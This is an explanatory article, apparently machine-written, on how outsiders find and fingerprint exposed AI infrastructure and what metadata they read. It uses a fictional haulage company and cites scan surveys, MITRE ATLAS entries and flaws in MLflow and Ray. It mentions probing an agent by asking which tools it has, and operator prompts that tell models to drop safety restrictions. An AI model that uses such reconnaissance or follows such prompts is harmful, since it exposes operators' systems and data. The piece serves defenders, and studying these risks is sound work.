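# Reconnaissance of AI infrastructure with AI tools, and how to limit exposed metadata

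## The parts of an AI deployment and what reconnaissance looks for

In computer security, reconnaissance is gathering information about a target before trying to break in. When an organisation runs its own AI systems, the sources of this information include the servers that run the model, the document stores it searches, and the programs through which it acts on other systems. Most of these return their name, version or contents in response to a simple request, because the parts of a deployment need such answers to work together. Many do not check whether a request comes from a colleague or a stranger, and the two often look the same.

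### One request, from chat page to booking system

Tarnbeck Freight is a fictional haulage company with an AI assistant on its website. A customer asks the assistant to move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday and tell them the price.

The customer types the question into the user interface, here a chat page. To draw the page and pass the question on, the browser needs a title, an icon, some scripts, and the address that the scripts call. The web server has to send all of these to the browser, so any visitor can read them.

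The page is the front end for an agent, a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The agent's configuration files or settings specify its tools, the data sources it can read, the instructions it follows and often the credentials it uses. The agent sends the instructions and tool list to the model with the customer's question, because the model has no other access to them.

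The agent reaches the model through a gateway, a single entry point that checks keys, applies limits and forwards each request to the right model. LiteLLM, which makes a gateway, describes a setup in which developers use an inference server without direct access to it. A gateway has to show clients which model names they can request and whether it accepts their key.

Next comes the inference server, which holds the model in memory and computes its outputs. It accepts inputs and returns outputs at a network address called an inference endpoint. Tarnbeck runs vLLM, an open-source inference server. KServe's *Open Inference Protocol*, a published standard, shows most clearly how much such a server must disclose to do its job. It requires a compliant server to offer health and metadata calls as well as inference. The server metadata gives the server's name, version and extensions. The model metadata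 gives the model's name, the software format it runs in, and the name, data type and dimensions of every input and output. A client needs the dimensions to form a valid request, and the software that spreads traffic over several servers needs the health calls to detect which servers are running.

The price of a changed delivery isn't stored in the model, so the agent searches Tarnbeck's tariff sheets. Tarnbeck keeps these in Qdrant, a vector database, which stores texts or images as lists of numbers so that a program can find similar items. Qdrant groups its entries into named collections. The agent needs the name of the right collection and the length of the number lists in it. Qdrant's operations include listing the collections, describing one, and reporting the software version.

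The agent changes the booking through a tool server. Tarnbeck's server offers one tool that looks up a consignment and another that changes a delivery date. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that lets an agent list a server's tools and call them. A tool server has to give each tool's name, purpose and inputs so that the model can choose between them. Since its July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has also required every server to offer a call that returns the server's identity, capabilities and protocol versions. When the agent calls the tool that changes the date, the tool server passes the change to the backend system, a booking database that Tarnbeck had for years before it had any AI. The backend receives the change as an ordinary request with valid credentials.

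Tarnbeck adapted an open model to its own correspondence and keeps each version in a model registry, a store of models and their versions that records how they were made and where they are deployed. Customer requests don't pass through the registry, but the inference server fetches the current version from it at startup, so the registry has to return names, version numbers and file locations.

Very few items in this list are mistakes. Tarnbeck's assistant would break without the descriptions, but Tarnbeck can decide who receives them.

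### What an outsider collects

Metadata is information about a system, as distinct from the data it processes. At Tarnbeck, the text of a customer's contract is data, while metadata includes the name of the collection that holds the contracts, the vLLM version number, and the description of the tool that changes delivery dates. An outsider can use a version number to look up published flaws. They may be able to use a model's name to download the same open model and practise on it in private. A tool list shows them what a hijacked agent could do.

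Reconnaissance can be passive or active. Passive discovery reads what others have already published or indexed, such as a company's engineering blog, its public code, or a search engine for internet-connected machines. Active discovery sends requests to the target. For the defender, the practical difference is that active discovery leaves entries in Tarnbeck's own logs, while any entries left by passive discovery are in someone else's. Researchers use both. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) took their list of public AI services from FOFA, a commercial index of internet-facing systems, and then sent requests to samples of those services.

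Either way, the observer has to identify the software that is responding. Fingerprinting means identifying software from characteristic features of its responses. Hou and colleagues used the default port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections), words in a page title, a phrase in a response header, and the small icon that a browser shows in its tab. A single feature can mislead, because different tools may share it. In their catalogue, vLLM has the same default port as two other tools, so an open port only suggests vLLM, and the observer needs something like the page title to confirm it.

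### Reachable, self-describing, usable, vulnerable

Reports on exposed AI systems often treat four different conditions as one. A system is reachable, or exposed, if someone can connect to it from the public internet. It is self-describing if it returns metadata without requiring credentials. It is usable without a login if someone without credentials can make it do its work, such as running a model, reading a database or calling a tool. It is vulnerable if its software contains a flaw that lets someone do something that neither its maker nor its operator intended.

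None of these follows from the one before. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), which measures devices at the edge of home and office networks, does not count an exposed language model from a port scan alone. It also requires a characteristic response from the application and then evidence of an actual model. Similarly, the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues counted in April 2025 were reachable and recognisable, but not necessarily open to anyone.

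A server can also be only partly protected. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, setting an access key on a vLLM server restricts only certain groups of addresses. Listing the models requires the key, but anyone who can reach the server can still see its version number, health check and current load, and can run the model through several unprotected addresses. An operator might reasonably assume that the key covers the whole server, and a scanner that tried only the protected addresses would report the server as locked.

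The hardest distinction to maintain is between a service that is usable without a login and one that is vulnerable. Ray is a framework for spreading computation over many machines, and its purpose is to run whatever code a client submits. Anyone who can reach its dashboard or job service can therefore run code on the cluster, according to Ray's *Security* page. Attackers exploited this in a campaign that the security company Oligo named ShadowRay. The behaviour has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, although it involves no programming error. For an operator, the remedy matters more than the label, because a patch does not help when the software is working as designed.

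Suppose Tarnbeck checks four of its machines, including a server where an engineer once tried Ollama, a popular program for running models on your own hardware.

| Machine | Reachable from the internet | Self-describing | Usable without a login | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Yes, on purpose | Title, icon, scripts | Yes, on purpose | No known flaw |
| vLLM server with a key, port left open by mistake | Yes | Version and health, not the model list | In part | No known flaw |
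| Qdrant database with default settings, behind a firewall | No | To anyone inside the network | To anyone inside the network | No known flaw |
| Forgotten Ollama trial server | Yes | Version and model names | Yes | Old release with a published flaw |

The trial server has the worst exposure of the four, and it is the only one that could be shut down without customers noticing. The Qdrant database would not appear in an internet scan, but a single firewall change could make it as open as the trial server, and it is already open to any intruder who gets inside the network.

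### Why exposure is common

A program that accepts network connections listens on one or more of its machine's addresses. The address 127.0.0.1 belongs to an interface that exists only inside the machine, so a program listening there accepts connections only from that machine. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, a guide to another model server, gives this address for deployments that need only local access. The address 0.0.0.0 means all interfaces, so a program listening there accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to. Whether that includes the internet depends mainly on the firewall and whether the machine has a public address.

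Many AI tools leave access control to the operator. By default, a self-hosted Qdrant database listens on all interfaces and requires no credentials, and Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* page calls such an instance "not secure". The page also points out that a developer's own computer probably has a firewall in front of it, while a rented server may not. A configuration that was harmless on a Tarnbeck engineer's laptop can therefore make the database public when someone copies it to a cloud machine, even if no one changes a setting.

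Other makers state the same assumption as a requirement. Vespa, whose search engine also handles vectors, says its hosts must not be exposed to the public internet because its internal protocols are unauthenticated by default. Ray "expects to run in a safe network environment". vLLM has the same problem because it is built on PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose communication between machines has no authorisation step "for performance reasons". PyTorch's communication component can open a second listener on all network interfaces, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. An operator who has secured the main endpoint may not know that this listener exists.

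*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, concludes from this pattern that exposure is a predictable result of how the software divides responsibility, and not simply carelessness. That seems right for Qdrant and older versions of Ray, but the paper's other main example, Ollama, is weaker. According to its documentation, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 unless someone changes the address, so Hou and colleagues are wrong to describe it as public by default. *InferD* acknowledges the local default but calls network-wide exposure the recommended configuration for several users, which goes further than Ollama's page does. The page explains how to change the address, though its worked examples for Mac and Linux use 0.0.0.0 with no warning about access control beside them. The security company Elastic notes in a detection rule for this case that Ollama has no authentication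 of its own, so an operator who copies that one line opens the model to everyone who can reach the machine.

Default security settings do improve, as Ray's have. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledged on behalf of Anyscale, the company behind Ray, that the open-source version enforced no login on its dashboard or programming interface until late 2025. Release 2.52 added an optional shared token. Ray turns token authentication on by default for local clusters from release 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Under 2.59, a cluster that an operator starts from the command line on a machine with no token still runs without authentication and only logs a warning. Installations that nobody upgrades keep the old behaviour, and they are likely to be the ones their operators have forgotten.

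### The MITRE ATLAS entries

Security teams usually take their terms for attacks on AI systems from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims. One is Reconnaissance, which covers both active and passive information gathering (MITRE, 2026). Another is Discovery, which covers only exploration by an intruder who is already inside the system. What is ordinarily called "passive discovery" therefore falls under Reconnaissance.

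Each technique has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define by the evidence for the technique. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Four entries bear directly on the metadata of a company like Tarnbeck, including Active Scanning and Discover AI Artifacts. Active Scanning, which MITRE labels Realized, covers probing the target directly, for instance for open ports that point to AI services. It also covers writing to a company's service address and studying the reply for signs that an agent manages the inbox, which a port scanner would not detect. Discover AI Artifacts, labelled Demonstrated, means searching private sources for the software behind the models, for registries and for code repositories. It generally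 requires the attacker to have some access already.

The remaining two concern agents. AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE added in April 2026, covers acquiring configuration files that an organisation has left public, which contain instructions, tool settings and sometimes credentials. Discover AI Agent Configuration covers agents on the victim's own systems. Its sub-entries list what an attacker wants to learn: which data sources the agent can read, which tools it has, what events trigger it, and which chains of function calls lead from a user's text to code execution. Both are labelled Demonstrated, one step below the label for Active Scanning. The lower label may reflect low visibility as much as low use, since a victim is unlikely to notice that someone has read a public file, and unnoticed activity is not recorded as an incident.

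Agents also blur the boundary between examining a system from outside and exploring it from inside. MITRE lists three ways to discover an agent's configuration: opening its dashboard, reading its files, and asking the agent what tools it has. The first two usually require some access. At Tarnbeck, any customer with the chat page open could try the third.

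## How scans find inference endpoints and what the endpoints disclose

A scanner can find Tarnbeck's forgotten Ollama server even though no web page links to it and nobody outside the company has its address. Scanners try addresses in bulk, so they need neither a link nor a company name. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), which much of the internet still uses, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and one well-connected machine can try a single port on all of them in about an hour.

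### From an address to a product name

Most people who look for AI servers begin with someone else's scan. Companies such as Censys, Shodan and FOFA repeatedly probe addresses across the internet and store the results: the open ports, the text and headers returned, and the certificate if the server presented one. Customers search these stored records, so the only trace in Tarnbeck's logs may be a weeks-old connection from the scanning company.

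The next stage is fingerprinting. For a 2025 count of Ollama servers, Cisco looked for Ollama's default port together with its name in the banner, the text a service returns when another program connects. Cisco also treated a header naming Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, as a sign of Ollama. That sign is doubtful because Ollama is written in Go and does not use Uvicorn, so the header points to another program in front of Ollama or to a decoy that imitates it.

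Scans that rely on the default port make the opposite error and miss servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) searched all 65,535 ports and found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than the default, some only a digit off. Censys suspects that these operators were trying to hide their servers. Changing the port doesn't hide a server from anyone who searches every port, but it does keep it out of studies like Cisco's.

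Certificates can also help scans. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 study, reports many services whose certificates name "localhost", the machine itself. The operators probably never expected an outsider to see these certificates.

Once a scanner has the product's name, it looks up in the public documentation which addresses return details such as the version and the installed models, then requests them and records the responses. Cisco found that about 89% of the endpoints it examined followed the address layout of OpenAI's API, which many makers have copied for compatibility. One short program can therefore query servers from many of them.

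### Hostnames from certificate logs

A server needs a certificate to serve pages over an encrypted connection. The certificate is a signed file that ties an encryption key to one or more hostnames. The organisations that sign certificates record nearly all of them in public logs, because the main browsers reject a certificate without proof of logging. Domain owners can use the logs to notice certificates that someone else obtained for their domains, but anyone can read the hostnames. If a Tarnbeck engineer obtains a certificate for a machine called "vllm-test" under the company's domain, that name becomes public almost at once, perhaps before the engineer has finished setting up the server.

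Besides hinting at a machine's purpose, a hostname helps a stranger reach the sites it hosts. One address can serve many sites, and the server chooses between them by the hostname in the request. A scan that knows only the address gets the default site. Hostnames matter even more for version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6), which has far too many addresses for anyone to try in turn. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* confirmed only one exposed Ollama server among the network-edge devices it measured. According to the paper, this result is not reassuring about IPv6 in general, since gateways and routers are unlikely places to run a language model.

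Certificate logs do not reveal every server. A wildcard certificate covers every name under a domain without listing them, and certificates from a company's private authority do not go into public logs. Many AI servers also have no hostname. Of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues collected, more than 210,000 had no domain name on record. Certificate logs would miss most of these, which are often quick experiments on rented machines. The logs are better at revealing servers that someone has named, which are more likely to include a company's real deployments.

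### How soon strangers find a new server

Measurements of this delay are scarce. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that the company Vectoral put online in late October 2026, made to look like LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers open to everyone. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Within a week, between 700 and 1,000 different addresses were contacting the decoys each day. These results come from one small group of servers run by a company that builds fraud detection, so five hours is only a rough indication. The figure also covers only malicious requests, and an index company's scanner may have come sooner. Still, if a Tarnbeck engineer opens a port in the morning and plans to add a login the next day, outsiders may contact the server before the login is in place.

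Indexes also pick up new products quickly. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. Someone with access to an index can then collect the addresses in minutes. Cisco's tool returned more than 1,000 of its 1,139 Ollama servers in the first ten minutes.

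### What the endpoints return

Hou and colleagues carried out the broadest survey of what such servers return to a stranger. They found 320,102 services that matched fingerprints for 15 popular programs. They refined the FOFA searches by hand and found an average of 2.8% false positives in the samples they checked. They then sent requests to 158 endpoints listed in the official documentation and sorted the endpoints into five classes of risk. Two authors sorted them independently and initially agreed on 82.4%. A third settled the disputes that the two could not resolve.

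Model information disclosure is among the most common of the five. An Ollama server's model list gives each model's name, size, compression format and date of last change. llama.cpp, another program for running models, can return the full path of the model file, which often contains a user or project name. ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, can return its job history, with settings, error messages and file paths. One history that the paper reproduces contains an earlier visitor's attempt to make the server open a remote command line.

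A model's name alone can identify its owner. Cisco found custom models whose names pointed to the party hosting them, and left those names out of its results. If Tarnbeck had called a model "tarnbeck-claims", the name would link an anonymous rented address to the company and its claims department.

System configuration disclosure reveals details of the machine running the service. ComfyUI's status call returns the operating system, memory, graphics card type, software versions and the options the operator used to start the program. In 41.28% of the instances that returned this information, those options included the instruction to listen on all network interfaces, which explains why they were exposed.

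The class Hou and colleagues call unauthorised access and resource abuse includes reading a server's job queue and submitting jobs to it. Someone who watches the queue for a few days can learn when the machine is idle and use it then.

They put lists of installed extensions, descriptions of internal components, and version numbers under vulnerabilities and reverse engineering. Version numbers can link a server to known flaws, as in the case of n8n, a workflow tool that people now use to connect agents to other services. Pogorelec reports that 76.1% of the n8n servers that show a version run a release in the affected range of at least one flaw with a severity score of 9.0 or higher out of 10. An attacker can therefore list candidate targets from stored records alone, although a version in the range does not prove that an attack would work, since the flaw may depend on a feature that the operator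 has turned off.

Their remaining class, sensitive content generation, is less about disclosure. It covers servers that let strangers produce harmful text or images, including servers that host models with "uncensored" in their names. Hou and colleagues did not test what these models would produce or attempt attacks in any class.

### Differences between products

The share of services that returned anything useful to an unauthenticated request varied greatly by product. Hou and colleagues could compare the endpoints of 13 products, ten of which are listed here.

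| Product | Use | Services found | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models on one's own hardware | 155,423 | 14.69% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for models | 37,242 | 0.02% |
| Jan | Chat program | 28,445 | 1.84% |
| NextChat | Chat page | 25,883 | 0.07% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Interactive programming | 24,531 | 6.63% |
| ComfyUI | Image-generation workflows | 15,219 | 5.72% |
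| Gradio | Demonstration pages | 9,729 | 0.06% |
| vLLM | Inference server | 6,077 | 0.32% |
| llama.cpp | Running compressed models | 4,234 | 7.53% |
| Llamafile | A model and its server in one file | 39 | 10.19% |

Hou and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to defaults. That is plausible for Ollama, which has no built-in login, and for Open WebUI, which is built around user accounts. Llamafile's rate is based on four servers.

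The explanation is weak for vLLM, which requires no key unless the operator sets one. Of the 6,077 services in the vLLM row, 5,775 were on the standard port for encrypted websites and only 189 on vLLM's default port. The fingerprint relied partly on the page title, and a bare vLLM server has no titled home page, so many of these services were probably websites that mention vLLM, or chat pages and gateways in front of it. The Jan results may also include unrelated websites, because "Jan" is also a first name and a short form of January, and 28,421 of its 28,445 services were on the website port. The low rates for these two products may reflect how the search identified services more than how carefully operators secured them.

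ComfyUI's numbers are also hard to interpret. By the paper's breakdown, nearly half of the ComfyUI services were under nine web domains with no evident connection to AI. Hou and colleagues infer that a hosting system was creating copies from a template, but a catch-all page containing the search terms would leave the same record in an index. The paper also reports that only 5.72% of ComfyUI services responded to any request, yet 10.54% returned their job history. Because these figures conflict, the ComfyUI rates are best read as rough magnitudes.

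### What 155,423 Ollama hosts returned

Ollama made up almost half of the collection, so Hou and colleagues began with a random sample of 877 hosts to limit the load on strangers' machines. Of these, 309 (35.23%) responded. More than half of the responses were what the paper calls template responses, generic replies similar in size and content that carried no information about a model or a server. Hou and colleagues suggest default configurations, placeholder pages or defences against automated probing as possible causes. After they removed these replies with a script, 134 hosts remained, or 15.28% of the sample.

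The full survey then probed all 155,423 hosts and found 22,831 responsive Ollama servers, a rate of 14.69%. This agrees with the result from the sample of 877 hosts, which has a sampling error of about 2.4 percentage points. Without the filter, extrapolating from the sample would have given an estimate of nearly 55,000 responsive servers.

| Information or action requested | Hosts that responded | Share of all 155,423 |
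|---|---|---|
| Software version | 22,503 | 14.48% |
| Models running at the time | 22,375 | 14.40% |
| Details of a model | 15,452 | 9.94% |
| List of installed models | 7,001 | 4.50% |
| Generated text | 299 | 0.19% |

The paper's discussion gives 14.40% for model details, but in its table that figure belongs to the running models.

The table suggests that a stranger can read far more than they can use, though some of that gap may come from the method. A server that gives its version to a stranger without a login should normally list its models too, but fewer than a third did. Hosts that described a model also outnumbered hosts that listed their models by more than two to one, although a program normally needs the list to know which model to ask about. The paper does not explain either result. Proxies that block some requests and decoys that imitate only some of Ollama's calls could partly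 explain them.

The row for generated text is the least reliable. Hou and colleagues recorded 299 responses to requests for text, 300 for chat, 312 for downloading a model, 299 for uploading one, 306 for deleting one and 311 for creating one. Genuine servers would be unlikely to allow such different operations in almost equal numbers, so the counts suggest a group of about 300 hosts that return a success code to any request.

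### Short-lived hosts and a persistent core

A one-day survey can't distinguish a server that is always on from one that an engineer opened for an afternoon. *Silent Brothers* reports on 293 days of scans for Ollama by Censys and SentinelLABS, a research group at the security company SentinelOne. The scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries.

Of those hosts, 36% appeared exactly once. Another 13%, a persistent core of about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. Within this core, SentinelLABS describes about 5,000 hosts that were reachable 87% of the time on average and usually ran one or two models. An attacker looking for free computing power would want these hosts. Defenders would do well to start with them too, because a server that is still online after nine months is unlikely to disappear unless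 someone intervenes.

The hosts' responses also contained instructions that operators had written for their models. At least 201 hosts returned a standard prompt that tells the model to drop its safety restrictions. An operator who includes business rules or internal names in such instructions could disclose them in the same way.

SentinelLABS's most quoted result is that over 48% of hosts advertise tool calling. In Ollama, the "tools" label means only that the model can write a request to use a tool in the right format, so it doesn't show that the host can run code and reach other systems, as SentinelLABS takes it to. Ollama returns the request to the program that called it, and that program decides whether to carry it out. A host with a suitable model has the label even if no tool is connected. The 48% is therefore an upper limit on the hosts where a stranger could act through Ollama's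 own tool calling, and the true share could be much lower. Tarnbeck's trial server might well carry the label, although the engineer only used it to summarise emails.

### Why the counts disagree

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) reports over 25,000 Ollama servers on Shodan in April 2026. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026.

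| Count | Period | Starting list | Hosts | Hosts that passed a further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA | 155,423 | 22,503 gave a version |
| Cisco | 2025 | Shodan, default port | 1,139 | 214 answered a prompt |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Own scan, all ports | 21,100 | 10,600 after removal of likely decoys; about 1,500 answered a prompt |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Joint scan with Censys | 175,108 | About 23,000 seen more than 100 times |
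| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan, product label | Over 25,000 | None for the full set |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Own scan | 7,675 | 4,209 showed signs of outside access |

The largest gap between the counts comes from how long each study ran. Censys saw 21,100 hosts in one day, while its joint study with SentinelLABS counted every address that appeared over more than nine months. A cumulative count can also include the same machine several times. If Tarnbeck's trial server were in an engineer's home and the internet provider changed its address every month, a nine-month study would count it about nine times and a one-day study would count it once.

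Decoys matter almost as much. More than half of the hosts in Censys's first count were on one of Amazon's networks. Over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services, whereas no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. Few real machines run that many unrelated services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which halved the total. The cut-off is crude because a decoy that runs only Ollama would pass it.

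Counts vary because indexes differ in coverage and because searches of the same index use different criteria. insecurestack compares its April 2026 count of 25,000 with Cisco's 1,139 and infers 22-fold growth, allowing only that better indexing explains part of it. Most of that apparent growth came from differences in counting method. Cisco describes searching Shodan by port and banner text, while insecurestack used Shodan's own product label. Censys already counted 21,100 hosts in September 2025, the month to which insecurestack dates Cisco's scan. insecurestack's count is less than a fifth higher than that, though this comparison is also imperfect because Censys and Shodan are different indexes.

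The studies apply different tests. Rapid7 read model lists and sent no prompts, while Cisco sent a simple sum and checked the answer. Intruder, another security company, sent the word "Hello", and Censys asked every listed model about its purpose and its prompt. A response to a prompt is stronger evidence than a version number, but getting one uses a stranger's computing resources, which is one reason to avoid sending prompts.

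The choice of test explains much of the widest disagreement between the surveys, which is over the share of Ollama hosts that generate text on request. In the survey by Hou and colleagues, 0.19% did. In Censys's, 1,569 of 10,600 hosts, or about 15%, answered at least one of two prompts; 1,122 answered both, 371 only one and 76 only the other. Part of the gap comes from the denominators, because most of the 155,423 hosts in the Hou survey gave no useful response to any request. Counting only the 22,503 that returned a version raises the share that produced text to 1.3%, still about a tenth of Censys's.

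The rest probably comes from the requests. Ollama generates text only if the request names a model that the server has. Censys first read each server's model list, then used those names in its requests. Hou and colleagues describe sending requests to documented paths at known addresses, but they mention no step that fills in a model's name. Without that step, even a completely open server returns an error. Cisco's 18.8%, from a different index, is close to Censys's result. For an operator estimating what share of recognised Ollama servers will run a model for a stranger, 15 to 19% is a better figure than 0.19%.

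### Counts from the second half of 2026

Broader counts show rapid growth, though the results depend heavily on which products they include. In its final report for 2026, Censys found that the number of addresses with at least one of 44 AI-related products rose 63%, from 164,088 in October to 267,915 the following July. A preview of the report, published in the summer, gave about 183,000 and 294,000 for 43 products (Censys, 2026). The growth rates are nearly the same but the totals differ by about a tenth, so the trend seems more reliable than the totals.

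n8n alone accounts for 113,926 of the hosts in the final count, and many companies used it to automate office work before they had any AI. OpenClaw had no control panel to find in October 2025. If Censys includes it among the 44 products, and its numbers held up from April to July, it would account for about four-fifths of the increase. Growth in the software that Tarnbeck uses may be quite different. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, gives a figure of 97% for LiteLLM, the gateway that holds the keys to an organisation's other model accounts.

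The results of a smaller count from September 2026 also depend heavily on the test used. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required authentication at the web protocol level. The other 98% may include endpoints that still require a login, because many chat pages load for everyone and then require a password on the page itself. A test of the web protocol alone would not detect this.

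Rapid7's November scan, the most recent, adds evidence that strangers had already used many of the open servers. Anyone who can reach an unprotected Ollama server can list its models and also load or create new ones, which then appear in the list. Rapid7 found entries that suggest outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). On 3,091 servers, it found marker names that look like the work of automated tools, some of which included the server's own address. Another 1,817 had models loaded from a bare numeric address. When a server fetches such a model, whoever runs that address learns that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the operators had either not checked their model lists or not recognised the markers.

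The 54.8% figure could be too low because visitors can delete their entries and leave a clean list. It could also be too high if any of the 7,675 are decoys, since decoys would collect more entries than ordinary servers.

Names in these lists are also poor evidence of what a server runs. Rapid7 counted 1,190 servers that listed names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", which are commercial models that nobody can download. It supposes that these are small models that were renamed. Another kind of entry may cost the operator money. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud rather than on the server. If the operator had signed in to an Ollama account on the server, a stranger could use that account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it does not know how many servers were signed in.

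## What model registries and vector databases disclose

An exposed inference server reveals which models a company runs. A model registry shows where those models came from, how well they work and which ones customers depend on. A vector database holds the documents that the models search. Researchers have counted far fewer exposed registries and vector databases than inference servers, but one registry or database can disclose much more than an inference server.

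### Reading a registry entry

Tarnbeck's registry runs on MLflow, an open-source tool that is also an experiment tracker (a log of every attempt to train a model). One of Tarnbeck's models sorts damage claims, and the entry for its newest version might look like this.

| Field | Tarnbeck's entry | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | claims-triage | Tarnbeck uses AI to sort claims |
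| Version | 14, nine days after version 13 | The team is still changing the model |
| Lineage | An open base model, and a dataset called "claims-emails-2019-2025" | Which public model to study, and that the training data includes six or seven years of customers' emails |
| Training parameters | Three passes through the data, inputs cut off at 2,048 tokens | How to build a similar model, and that it ignores the end of a long email |
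| Metrics | 94% correct on ordinary claims, 71% on claims with altered invoices | Where the model fails |
| Storage path | A cloud storage address that includes a project name | Where the model file is, and how Tarnbeck names its projects |
| Deployment stage | Production | Which of the 14 versions handles real claims |
| Author | j.okafor | Whom to target with a fake email, and the format of Tarnbeck's usernames |

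Some of these inferences are useful only with further access. Someone who knows a storage path, for example, normally still needs separate credentials to open the storage. The metrics are useful immediately because they show that the model is weak on altered invoices. Without them, an outsider would have to submit many test claims to discover this, and Tarnbeck might notice.

*Discover AI Artifacts*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, lists two uses for this kind of information: choosing what to copy or disrupt next, and adapting an attack to its target. The deployment stage helps an attacker choose a target, and the metrics help them adapt the attack.

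MLflow automatically records the username and the name of the training script, and adds the code version if the script is in a Git repository. Descriptions and tags are harder to predict, because engineers write them for colleagues and may mention a customer or an unresolved fault. Defenders also need much of this metadata, such as the lineage for an AI bill of materials, so leaving the fields empty is a poor way to protect it.

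### Public hubs and private trackers

A company that publishes a model on a public hub such as Hugging Face, the best-known one, wants strangers to see the base model, licence, training data and test results so they can decide whether to use it. The company may overlook the file history, which keeps earlier versions of corrected files, and the account name attached to each change. Public registries of agent tool servers are also open by design, but they list tools rather than models.

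A private tracker is meant for the team that trains the model. The hub shows only the version the company chose to release, while the tracker also holds failed runs and abandoned datasets. Outsiders usually see these only because someone made a mistake with a firewall or a login. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, some of them at large technology companies. According to the researcher, the exposed data can include training datasets, training settings and sometimes raw data.

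MLflow's login is optional, and turning it on has not always restricted what each user can see. OffSeq's vulnerability tracker entry *CVE-2026-2734* reports that in versions up to 3.9.0, any logged-in user could list every version of every model, with its description, tags and storage address. A contractor with access to one test model at Tarnbeck could have listed all the others. Version 3.10.0 fixed this. Shodan's *CVE-2026-3198* describes a similar flaw in version 3.9.0 that let any logged-in user list the secrets, endpoints and model definitions of MLflow's built-in gateway. The entry gives API keys as an example of what leaks, but the name of the affected call refers to "secret infos", so it may return only descriptions of the keys.

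The security company CrowdSec points out that an MLflow server also holds credentials for file storage and a database, and often for the machines that train and run the models. In August 2026 attackers were stealing such credentials through a flaw in MLflow that let an outsider make the server send a request and return the reply. They directed the server's requests to the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine collect temporary credentials. SecurityWeek, citing the security company watchTowr, reports that the attacks began within hours of the flaw being given its catalogue number. The flaw affects all versions before 3.15.0, including 3.10.0, which had added a protection against such requests that attackers could bypass. A team that had upgraded to 3.10.0 to stop the listing of models was therefore still at risk.

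### What a vector database shows before anyone opens a record

Other vector databases have collections like Qdrant's. Each record usually stores content along with its vector, a list of numbers. Qdrant calls this content the payload. Chroma stores a text, called a document, and optional labelled fields. Milvus and Weaviate use a schema, which lists a collection's fields and each field's data type. Qdrant requires no schema, but its description of a collection lists the fields the operator has indexed for filtering.

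Suppose Tarnbeck's Qdrant database has a collection called "damage_claims_auto". Its description shows 8,412 records, a vector length of 1,536, and five indexed fields: "customer_tier", "claim_value", "insurer_ref", "fraud_score" and "auto_approved". From this, a stranger can infer that Tarnbeck ranks its customers, that software scores claims for fraud and approves some of them, and that an insurer is involved in others. The description doesn't reveal the score at which a claim fails or whether a person checks the approvals, but someone planning a false claim would now know to look for both.

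Changes in the record count can reveal how quickly Tarnbeck receives claims. If the count rises to 8,530 a week later, the company may be receiving about 17 claims a day. That estimate would be too high if Tarnbeck splits each claim into several records, as many systems do with long documents.

Vector length can suggest which embedding model converted the text into vectors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers per vector by default, and Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024. Length doesn't always identify the model, because an older OpenAI model also produces 1,536.

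A record in an exposed vector database usually includes the original text, stored beside its vector so that a chatbot can use it. Orca Security, which investigated exposed databases on several platforms, warns against assuming they hold "just embeddings". It found national identity numbers, medical records, cloud access keys, and facial recognition records tied to employees' profiles. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open Qdrant database that held over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.

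### Recovering text from vectors

Some organisations store only the vectors, or keep the text in a separate, better protected database. This helps only if nobody can turn the vectors back into text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines this reversal, called inversion, for an embedding model φ that converts a text x into a vector e = φ(x). The attacker has only e and tries to produce a text x̂ that is approximately equal to x.

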